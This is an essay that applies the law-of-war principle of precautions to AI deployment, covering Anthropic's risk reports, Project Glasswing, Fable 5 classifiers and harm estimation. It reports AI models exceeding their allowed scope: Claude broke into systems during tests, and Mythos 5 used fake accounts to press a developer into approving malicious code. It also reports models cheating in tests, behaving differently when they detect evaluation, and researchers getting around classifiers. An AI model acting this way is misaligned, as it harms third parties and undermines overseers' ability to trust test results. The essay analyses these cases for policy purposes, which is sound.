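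Anthropic did not apply this care to everyone who had such access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated threat actors, and that such a person could probably have got a job with one.

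A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Anthropic later used a model to check every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 that remained, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

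As in Belgrade, the reviewers had an incomplete picture of what they were checking. Anthropic's February risk report had not covered the feedback platforms. Tests of the classifiers, however good, could not have shown that the classifiers were off. A developer can test a safeguard's strength before release, as in a weapons review, but also has to keep checking that it is running everywhere it should be.

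The need to verify also applies to a test's containment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four break-ins by Claude to evaluations from one outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which staff found only while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

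### What tests of a model can miss

A test can miss a capability if the model has become too capable for the test to measure. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of AI research ability have saturated, so they no longer register improvement. The company has to rely more on judgement, including surveys of its own staff, and reviewers can interpret such evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive non-public data, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

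METR had also reviewed the corresponding part of the February report. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based only on the evidence Anthropic originally presented. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Later evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but under the law of targeting, turning out to be right would not be enough. A commander who bombs an unverified building that happens to be a barracks has still failed to verify the target, and a developer that deploys on weak evidence has failed in much the same way.

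Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Weapons testing has no good parallel to this, because a bomb falls the same way on a test range as in combat. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for its earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

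A small experiment on the related Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the results fit the concern that a model will behave better because it believes someone is checking.

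OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A developer therefore cannot simply assume that a model does better in tests than in real use and subtract a margin from its test results.

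An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard test results can be to interpret. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain the improvement. Anyone who already expected improvement could take the results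 as confirmation, as the analysts in Kabul did with the water containers.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that without countermeasures, test results may misrepresent how a model behaves in the world. The possible remedies it surveys are making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and directly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

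Anthropic lists four limitations of its own case on misalignment in the August risk report:

- Its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.
- Awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

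These limitations are connected. Mowshowitz points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. He also notes that much of the evidence against covert abilities comes from evaluations, which a covert model might recognise. The February and August reports reflect the resulting uncertainty. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low after the cybersecurity incidents, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

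### A doubt rule for deployment

A rule based on Articles 50 and 52 might require a developer to treat a model as having a dangerous capability if substantial doubt remains after all feasible testing. It might also require the developer to withhold access that depends on a safeguard running, or on who a user is, if there is substantial doubt about either.

Anthropic has followed the part about capabilities at least once. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and other mass-casualty weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need as clearly as it had for earlier models.

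How strict the rule is depends on what "substantial" means, as it does in the British manual. If any doubt were enough, Anthropic's four limitations would keep every frontier model in the most restrictive category, because completing tests would not remove them. But if the developer alone decides what is substantial, the rule adds little to current practice. An outside reviewer with access like METR's in November could at least say whether a doubt seemed serious.

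For users, the presumption has to be reversed. The wartime rule favours the person whose status is uncertain, because a mistake would kill that person. A dangerous model mostly puts outsiders at risk, so protecting them means denying uncertain users some kinds of access. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, and screening catches 99% of such people but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. It would reject about 1,000 innocent applicants for each attacker it stopped. That ratio would be indefensible for an air force, but a developer might accept it if rejected applicants kept the ordinary model and could appeal. The burden would fall mainly on legitimate researchers without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

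The required certainty should also vary with the stakes. Under Schmitt and Schauss's formula, if an unsafe open-weights release would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, the developer would need to be more than 99% confident that the release is safe. A restricted release needs less confidence, because the developer can limit the harm by cutting off access. But the formula would also allow the release of a sufficiently profitable or useful model on weak evidence, so the rule also needs something like Haque's minimum level of certainty. Models that recognise tests make that minimum hard to meet, because they make the evidence less reliable.

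Someone would also have to argue the case for doubt before a release, as Said recommended for drone strikes. Anthropic gave this role partly to Claude, which reviewed the misalignment section in 24 minutes. Claude judged one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can require an outside review of the report but has not done so. A reviewer who cannot delay a decision is in much the same position as the officer who questioned the Belgrade target.

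Developers would spend time and computing power following the rule and would lose some customers, which gives them a reason to redefine the capability instead of resolving the doubt. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give relevant actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since a vague threshold is hard to test against. Mowshowitz would still like developers to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. A doubt rule could hold the model under review to the existing threshold and apply any new definition only to the next model.

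## Choosing the least harmful means, and warning those at risk

Even after an attacker has verified a target and satisfied the proportionality rule, Article 57 governs how to strike it and whether to strike a different target instead. If a heavy bomb would kill eight civilians, a lighter one would kill two, and either would destroy the target, the attacker may not drop the heavy one, even if eight deaths would not be excessive.

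### Planning one strike

A workshop that repairs tanks might stand between a river and a block of flats. *Considering the Principle of Precautions* (Neuman, 2017) describes most of the adjustments an attacker could make. Neuman used to head the Israeli military's international law department and had to apply these rules during fighting.

The planners might start by choosing a guided bomb with a small charge, which could wreck the machinery and leave the flats standing. A fuse that delays the explosion by a few milliseconds lets the bomb go off inside the workshop, which should reduce the danger from fragments. The planners can also choose the point of impact and the angle of approach. Pilots in the 1991 Gulf War were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river instead of on houses. An aircraft attacking the workshop could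 fly parallel to the flats for the same reason.

The time of the attack is harder to choose. Quéguiner recalls that the Allies bombed factories in occupied Europe when the workers were away, and that American forces in 2003 tried to strike Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. But people are usually at home at night, so a night attack on the workshop would spare the mechanics but endanger the families next door. The planners would need to find out when both buildings are nearly empty.

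Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends to the choice of weapon. Danielle Infeld argued in 1992 that no rule requires an attacker to use the most discriminating weapon, as long as the attack is proportionate. Quéguiner considers this too narrow and argues that a state must use the precision weapons it has whenever practically possible, though it need not buy any, even if it can afford to. Neuman gives commanders more discretion, and would let one who has few guided missiles save them for later in a long war.

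Some critics object that a duty to use the most precise weapon would discourage states from developing precise weapons. Quéguiner replies that armies want precision anyway, for military reasons. The same reply holds for AI safeguards only if the safeguards also have commercial value, as they do when a developer cannot responsibly sell a model without them.

Article 57(3) governs the choice of target rather than the choice of weapon. An attacker who wants to cut enemy communications might bomb a telephone exchange in a city, or transmission lines at a vital point far from any town. If the military advantage is similar, the attacker must choose the lines, because attacking them is expected to put civilians in less danger. A 1956 draft of the rule was closer to a recommendation, but the Protocol made it binding.

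### What a developer can choose

A developer that has decided a model is worth using has several ways to limit the harm:

- Internal use only. Outsiders cannot misuse the model, though it can still escape from a test environment.
- Vetted users. The developer admits only people or organisations it has checked.
- Staged access. A small group gets the model first, and the developer admits more people as it learns how they use it.
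- Misuse filters. Separate software blocks dangerous requests or answers.
- Removal of a capability. The developer trains the model without certain material, or trains the knowledge out afterwards. This can protect people even when filters fail, but legitimate users lose the capability too.
- Hosted access instead of open weights. Filters and monitoring keep working after release.

These options can be combined, just as an attack planner can use a smaller bomb and strike when fewer civilians are nearby. Under the duty to choose means, the developer would compare ways of releasing one model, while under Article 57(3) it would consider whether a different model or product could bring a similar benefit with less danger.

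### Mythos Preview, Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic used most of these options in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

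Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. These organisations build or maintain important software, and include Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, and on 2 June it announced that it would add about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

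A week later Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

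Classifiers make mistakes, and Anthropic chose to block some harmless requests rather than risk letting harmful ones through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers will then usually reach only material inside the margin. The pilots who lined up on bridges similarly could not prevent every miss but could influence where the bombs fell. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so more users with legitimate questions were blocked.

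The government tested this approach almost immediately, imposing export controls on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding work more often.

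Readers could also suspect that Anthropic's account of its model's abilities was marketing. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes between finding a flaw and developing an exploit for it. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

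The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw.

This evidence supports the restriction, because exploit development is what attackers would have gained from open access. It gives weaker support to the claim that defenders needed this particular model. If they could have found most of the flaws with an older model for the same money, a rule based on Article 57(3) would favour giving them the older one. Epoch AI does credit Mythos Preview with raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter. Because people have to check the reports,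 this may save enough time that the older model would not offer a similar advantage.

### How much loss an attacker may refuse

A developer nearly always gives up some advantage by restricting a release, and Article 57(3) applies only where the options offer similar advantages. The advantages need not be identical, since Quéguiner accepts that this may be unrealistic in practice. An attacker therefore has to accept some loss, but the treaty does not specify how much.

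Neuman illustrates the related duty to choose means with an Israeli air strike on a house where all the senior leaders of an armed group were meeting. To limit civilian harm, the air force hit only one floor, but the leaders were on another and the strike failed. Neuman argues that the duty to take precautions does not require the one-floor attack if a commander reasonably expects that destroying the whole building is much more likely to succeed. The larger attack would still have to pass the proportionality test. Neuman would also let a commander reject a ground raid that put troops at much higher risk than an air strike.

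So an attacker can reject a less harmful option that would be much less effective, but probably not one that would be only slightly less effective. Neuman was speaking in a personal capacity, and about customary law because Israel has not joined the Protocol. Other lawyers may expect attackers to give up more effectiveness to protect civilians.

If a developer counts revenue as part of the advantage, a restricted release will almost never offer an advantage similar to that of a general release, and the rule will have almost no effect. Revenue should be left out, just as lost sales should not count towards feasibility. A better measure of advantage is what people can do with the model that they could not do before.

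By that measure, Fable 5 offers most users nearly the same advantage as Mythos 5, because more than 95% of sessions never trigger the weaker model. Giving everyone Mythos 5 would have helped those users very little and helped attackers a great deal, so the borrowed rule would have forbidden it. The two options did not offer biologists a similar advantage, since Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic therefore planned a separate programme in which selected researchers would use the model without those filters.

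Article 57(3) is much less help in deciding whether to release Fable 5 to the public. Keeping the model within Project Glasswing would have been safer, but programmers, scientists and everyone else outside the programme would have gone without it. The two options offer advantages too different for the rule to choose between them, so the developer has to weigh expected harm against expected benefit. If it chooses a general release, it must still take whatever steps are feasible to minimise harm, because that duty does not require a second option of similar value.

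Anthropic accepted some commercial loss to make the general release safer. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this "carries real costs for us with customers". A developer that calls a similar measure infeasible would need to explain how its position differs.

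A developer could also avoid the rule by describing its purpose broadly. Anthropic's stated goal is to bring advanced AI "to as many users as possible", as quickly and safely as it can. If the number of users is itself the goal, any restriction is a loss, just as a one-floor strike is a failure if the goal is to flatten the building. A workable rule would require the developer to name the uses it wants to enable before choosing how to release the model, and then to say which of those uses each safer option would prevent.

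### What makes a warning effective

The duty to warn applies "unless circumstances do not permit". *Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that this differs from the feasibility standard for other precautions.

The exception to the duty to warn mostly protects surprise. When armies bombarded besieged towns, a warning did little harm to the attack, because the defenders could not move the town. Under the Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, commanders were to announce a bombardment so that non-combatants could leave. Aircraft made surprise more valuable, and some writers concluded that the duty was obsolete. Quéguiner disagrees and points to NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, when the alliance controlled the air and still issued warnings.

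A warning works only if people can act on it. A broadcast in a language they do not understand is useless, and so is a message to officials hundreds of miles from a town that has been cut off. A warning can also come too late or too early. A UN inquiry into the 2006 war in Lebanon found that Israeli forces had reportedly given some warnings only two hours before a threatened attack. NATO warned Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it might attack the state broadcaster in Belgrade, but did not attack until 23 April, by which time the threat no longer seemed plausible. NATO also said that it had warned foreign journalists to stay away, but this did not help the Yugoslav staff.

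A general warning, such as a radio announcement listing the kinds of buildings that an air force will attack, can be enough for an obvious military site. People who work at a power station or a broadcaster may need a more specific warning, because they cannot stay away from work for the whole war. Civilians who remain after a warning are still civilians, and the attacker owes them the same precautions as before.

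"Roof knocking" is the most disputed form of warning. Israeli forces in Gaza have dropped small munitions on roofs to warn the people inside that a larger bomb is coming. Israel has defended the practice as a last, specific warning for people who did not leave after phone calls or leaflets. A UN fact-finding mission led by Richard Goldstone concluded in 2009 that it was ineffective as a warning and itself a form of attack on the civilians in the building. A UN inquiry into the 2014 war found cases in which residents did not understand the signal or had too little time to get out.

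The people inside have to recognise an explosion as a warning and then run outside, when shelter might seem safer, though supporters can reasonably say that a frightening warning is better than none. Security researchers face a milder version of this problem when they publish a working exploit to force a slow company to fix a flaw, because anyone can then use the exploit.

### Early access as a warning

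Project Glasswing gave software makers something close to an advance warning and a tool for responding to it. Partners with large security teams could use both. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Open-source software was harder to protect because the people who maintain it are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. Almost five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) checked the results for the security firm VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed. Its dashboard listed 421 as patched, and Garrity could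 not reconcile the two counts of fixed flaws.

The dashboard does show progress. On 22 May, it listed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws as patched, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 of 5,087. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The low share is partly due to recent reports, since patches take time to write. However, patches protect only the users who install them.

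Some of the warnings were also hard to use. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Ratings like these do little to help a maintainer with a few spare hours a week decide which report to read first. Other reports came late, and maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them.

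Most of the model's findings have not reached anyone who could fix them. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. So when it released Fable 5 in June, it could not rely on defenders having repaired their software, and the public's safety depended heavily on the classifiers.

Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a public description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial answer, it publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the details that does not reveal them. Anyone can check the details against the hash once they are released, but until then the hash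 cannot show whether a flaw is serious.

### When a warning reaches attackers

Word of a software flaw can reach attackers before a fix is released, as may have happened with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers scheduled emergency updates for 21 October 2026, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes rumours from before then that working exploits had leaked. Amazon later identified an attempted attack from 17 October, which fits the rumours, although the attacker could have found the flaws independently.

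Website owners who heard the news early could do little. People circulated temporary settings that might reduce the risk, but when asked whether one would be enough, a core PHP developer replied that only an upgrade would work. Some sites went into maintenance mode. The updates covered four recent versions of PHP, but according to the rumours, attacks might work on much older ones.

Releasing the fix then alerted more attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity soon after the fix was released and notes that many servers were running outdated versions. The damage seems to have been limited at first, judging by SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

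In war, a warning may let the enemy escape or prepare. A warning about a software flaw may show criminals where to attack the people it was meant to protect. An exception for circumstances that "do not permit" a warning would therefore justify withholding details of an unpatched flaw from the public, but not from the people who can write the patch. They should hear first and in private, and everyone else should hear when there is an update to install.

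Advance notice of a new model would give attackers little they could use, because they cannot use the model until the developer releases it. If the developer told hospitals, banks and software maintainers a month ahead that a public model would be much better at writing exploits, they would have time to install the patches they already have. The developer would mainly lose the secrecy of its launch plans, which is a commercial interest and a poor reason not to warn. The case for notice is strongest before an open-weights release, since the developer cannot recall the model if defenders turn out to need longer.

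## Estimating harm and setting who must approve it

A commander can avoid an excessive attack only if someone has forecast the harm. American forces do this with a fixed procedure called collateral damage estimation, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out step by step. A later edition is classified.

### Five levels of analysis

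An analyst first confirms that other staff have identified the target and that the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) allow the strike. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a reference table, and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where restrictions on the weapon or its use usually shrink the area.

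| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a low estimate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Any of those weapons, without tactical restrictions |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon, with no particular warhead chosen | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | In most cases, an explosion underground or inside the target, near buildings of a known type | That warhead with a delayed fuse |
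| 5 | A forecast number of civilian casualties | A strike at the times of day when the forecast is within the limit |

Each radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely error in hitting the target. Let *d* be the distance from the aim point within which 90% of the weapons land, and *t* the distance within which 90% of errors in the target's recorded position fall. The total error is √(*d*² + *t*²). For example, if *d* is 6 metres and *t* is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres.

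People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the radius ends where someone standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and measures damage to buildings instead. Its hazard area is smaller partly because the bomb explodes underground and partly because the test no longer covers people outdoors.

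A strike that passes at one of the first four levels never gets a casualty estimate. The analyst produces one at Level 5, when the earlier levels have failed or when the case requires it from the start. A target with both military and civilian uses always requires one, and so does a target where the enemy is using civilians as unwilling human shields. For each building the calculation is

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

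The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is normally 1 if the inner half of the radius reaches their building and 0.25 if only the outer half does.

Suppose the flats beside an ammunition depot have 20,000 square feet of floor space, and the outer half of the radius covers a quarter of it. With two people per 1,000 square feet by day and eight at night, the forecast is 2.5 casualties by day, which the analyst rounds up to three, and ten at night. If the limit is five, the estimate is low, with the restriction "Day attack only". If the inner half of the radius covered the same floor space, the forecasts would be ten and 40, and the estimate would be high at any hour.

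### The casualty cut-off value

That limit is the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. If the forecast exceeds it, the strike needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision. They also normally set the limit, separately for each operation. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reports of high expected damage in 2003 went up the chain of command without anyone having to decide to send them.

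The best-known threshold comes from the invasion of Iraq that year. According to Human Rights Watch, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorise any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, gave a slightly lower threshold in an interview quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. He said that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without special approval, but one expected to kill 30 had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

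Later values depended on the target. Peter Gersten, a retired officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the value would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander. For most targets it was zero during much of the Obama administration, until U.S. commanders got looser rules at the end of 2016.

The expected number of civilian deaths determines who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. An attack expected to kill two civilians may be illegal if it would achieve almost nothing, while one expected to kill 40 may be legal if the military advantage is great enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method does not change a commander's rights or obligations under the law of war. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that a cut-off of zero is much stricter than the law and can prolong a war, giving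 the enemy time to commit atrocities.

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that without such a number, officers did not have to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. Both may be right that a number prompts useful discussion, but how useful it is depends on how good the casualty estimate is.

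### What the estimate leaves out

Under the routine, planners count passers-by, including drivers, only if they can predict that they will be there. They also assume that weapons will work as designed. They leave out secondary explosions, such as a weapons cache blowing up, because nobody can measure or predict them consistently. For the ammunition depot, the estimate therefore omits what may be the main danger to the flats.

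In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, according to the Pentagon, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the commander who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and would have refused if he had.

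An estimate that is too low makes a strike look safer than it is. Because the estimate also determines who must approve the strike, a low one can leave the decision with a more junior officer who has less time and fewer staff to find the mistake.

Casualty estimates include some of a strike's knock-on effects and omit others. Specialists model chemical plumes and floods, and analysts add the resulting casualties to the total. But the formula itself covers only people within reach of the weapon, so it would omit a patient who died a week later because the strike had cut off a hospital's electricity.

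The largest gap in the estimate is probably misidentification. According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from attacking the wrong target. The analyst checks that someone has identified the target but does not repeat the identification, so if planners have mistaken a family's house for a command post, the estimate may leave out the family.

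The instruction acknowledges many of these limits. It warns commanders never to treat the forecast as a precise casualty count, and tells analysts to state their assumptions, such as which neighbouring building they used in the calculation. A weak building produces a higher forecast than a strong one. The French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) similarly presents estimation as a decision aid, not a restrictive framework.

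### Strikes planned in months and in minutes

American planners estimated the damage from striking fixed targets many months before the 2003 Iraq war. A senior official told Human Rights Watch that planners briefed President Bush on 24 to 28 targets with high damage estimates, of which American forces eventually hit 20. They had already dropped or modified many others. The organisation spent a month investigating in Iraq and found that this process had mostly worked well for planned targets.

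Estimating harm in advance worked badly when American forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders at short notice. None of the 50 air strikes on these leaders killed its intended target, and four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said some of these strikes lacked an adequate damage estimate because of perceived time pressure.

The intelligence was also poor. American forces located some leaders by their satellite phones, which gave their position only to within 100 metres. If *t* in the error formula is 100 metres and *d* is 10, the total error is about 100 metres, and a more accurate bomb would hardly reduce it.

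For strikes that cannot wait, the 2015 instruction allows a "field" estimate, usually made aloud by aircrew or an observer on the ground. It describes this as a degraded form of the method and calls for a certified analyst in the chain of approval. Field estimates typically may not use Level 4, which takes the most care to get right because it relies on accurate knowledge of nearby buildings and on burying the warhead.

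A developer could adopt the same restriction. The developer then could not justify an urgent release with a complicated safety argument that nobody had time to check. It would need a simpler precaution, such as giving the model to only a few vetted users.

### Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks also have levels, but these measure what a model can do. In the April 2025 framework that OpenAI has said it will rewrite, the levels that matter most are High and Critical:

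- Biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat by itself once connected to laboratory equipment.
- Cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad instruction.
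- AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One test for Critical is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

A model rated High needs stronger security. If the risk is biological, chemical or cyber, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate ones.

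The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research in important fields. For AI research, this threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation.

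Anthropic has changed its policy on what happens when a threshold is crossed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The main recommendation at each threshold is that a developer make a strong argument for safety.

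At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides at both levels, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. A higher level therefore brings stricter safeguards but not a more senior approver. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review its risk reports and plans at least one such review for the automated research threshold, but reviewing a report is different from approving a deployment. It would eventually like third parties to judge whether every developer's safety arguments are adequate.

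A warhead's blast radius describes how far its effects reach, but a casualty estimate also requires the number of people within that radius. Similarly, a capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it. Two models with the same biological capability may carry very different risks if one is open to the public and the other is limited to 50 vetted laboratories. OpenAI considers the circumstances of deployment when it judges whether safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but this judgement is qualitative, with no numerical threshold above which someone else must decide.

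### A harm figure for a model

A developer could try to calculate the missing number. For one kind of misuse, expected deaths per year would be roughly

*N* × *p* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *p* is how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and *D* is the number of deaths if an attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, an increase of 0.1 percentage points and 10,000 deaths, the model would add 100 expected deaths a year.

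The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesswork. If *N* could be from one to 100 and *p* from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the estimate ranges from one death to 10,000. Military analysts also work with rough data, and Garlasco recalls using old census figures for Iraq in 2003. But they can count buildings and test warheads, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of a terrorist attack with and without a chatbot's help.

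Usage data could narrow some of the range by putting an upper limit on one input, the share of users who misuse a model. When Anthropic searched the chats of about 50,000 contractors who had used its models without biological filters, it found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search missed nothing, the rate of such misuse among similar people is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 17,000. The public may differ from contractors whom a vendor has vetted, and even that rate would allow almost 6,000 misusers in a service with 100 million users.

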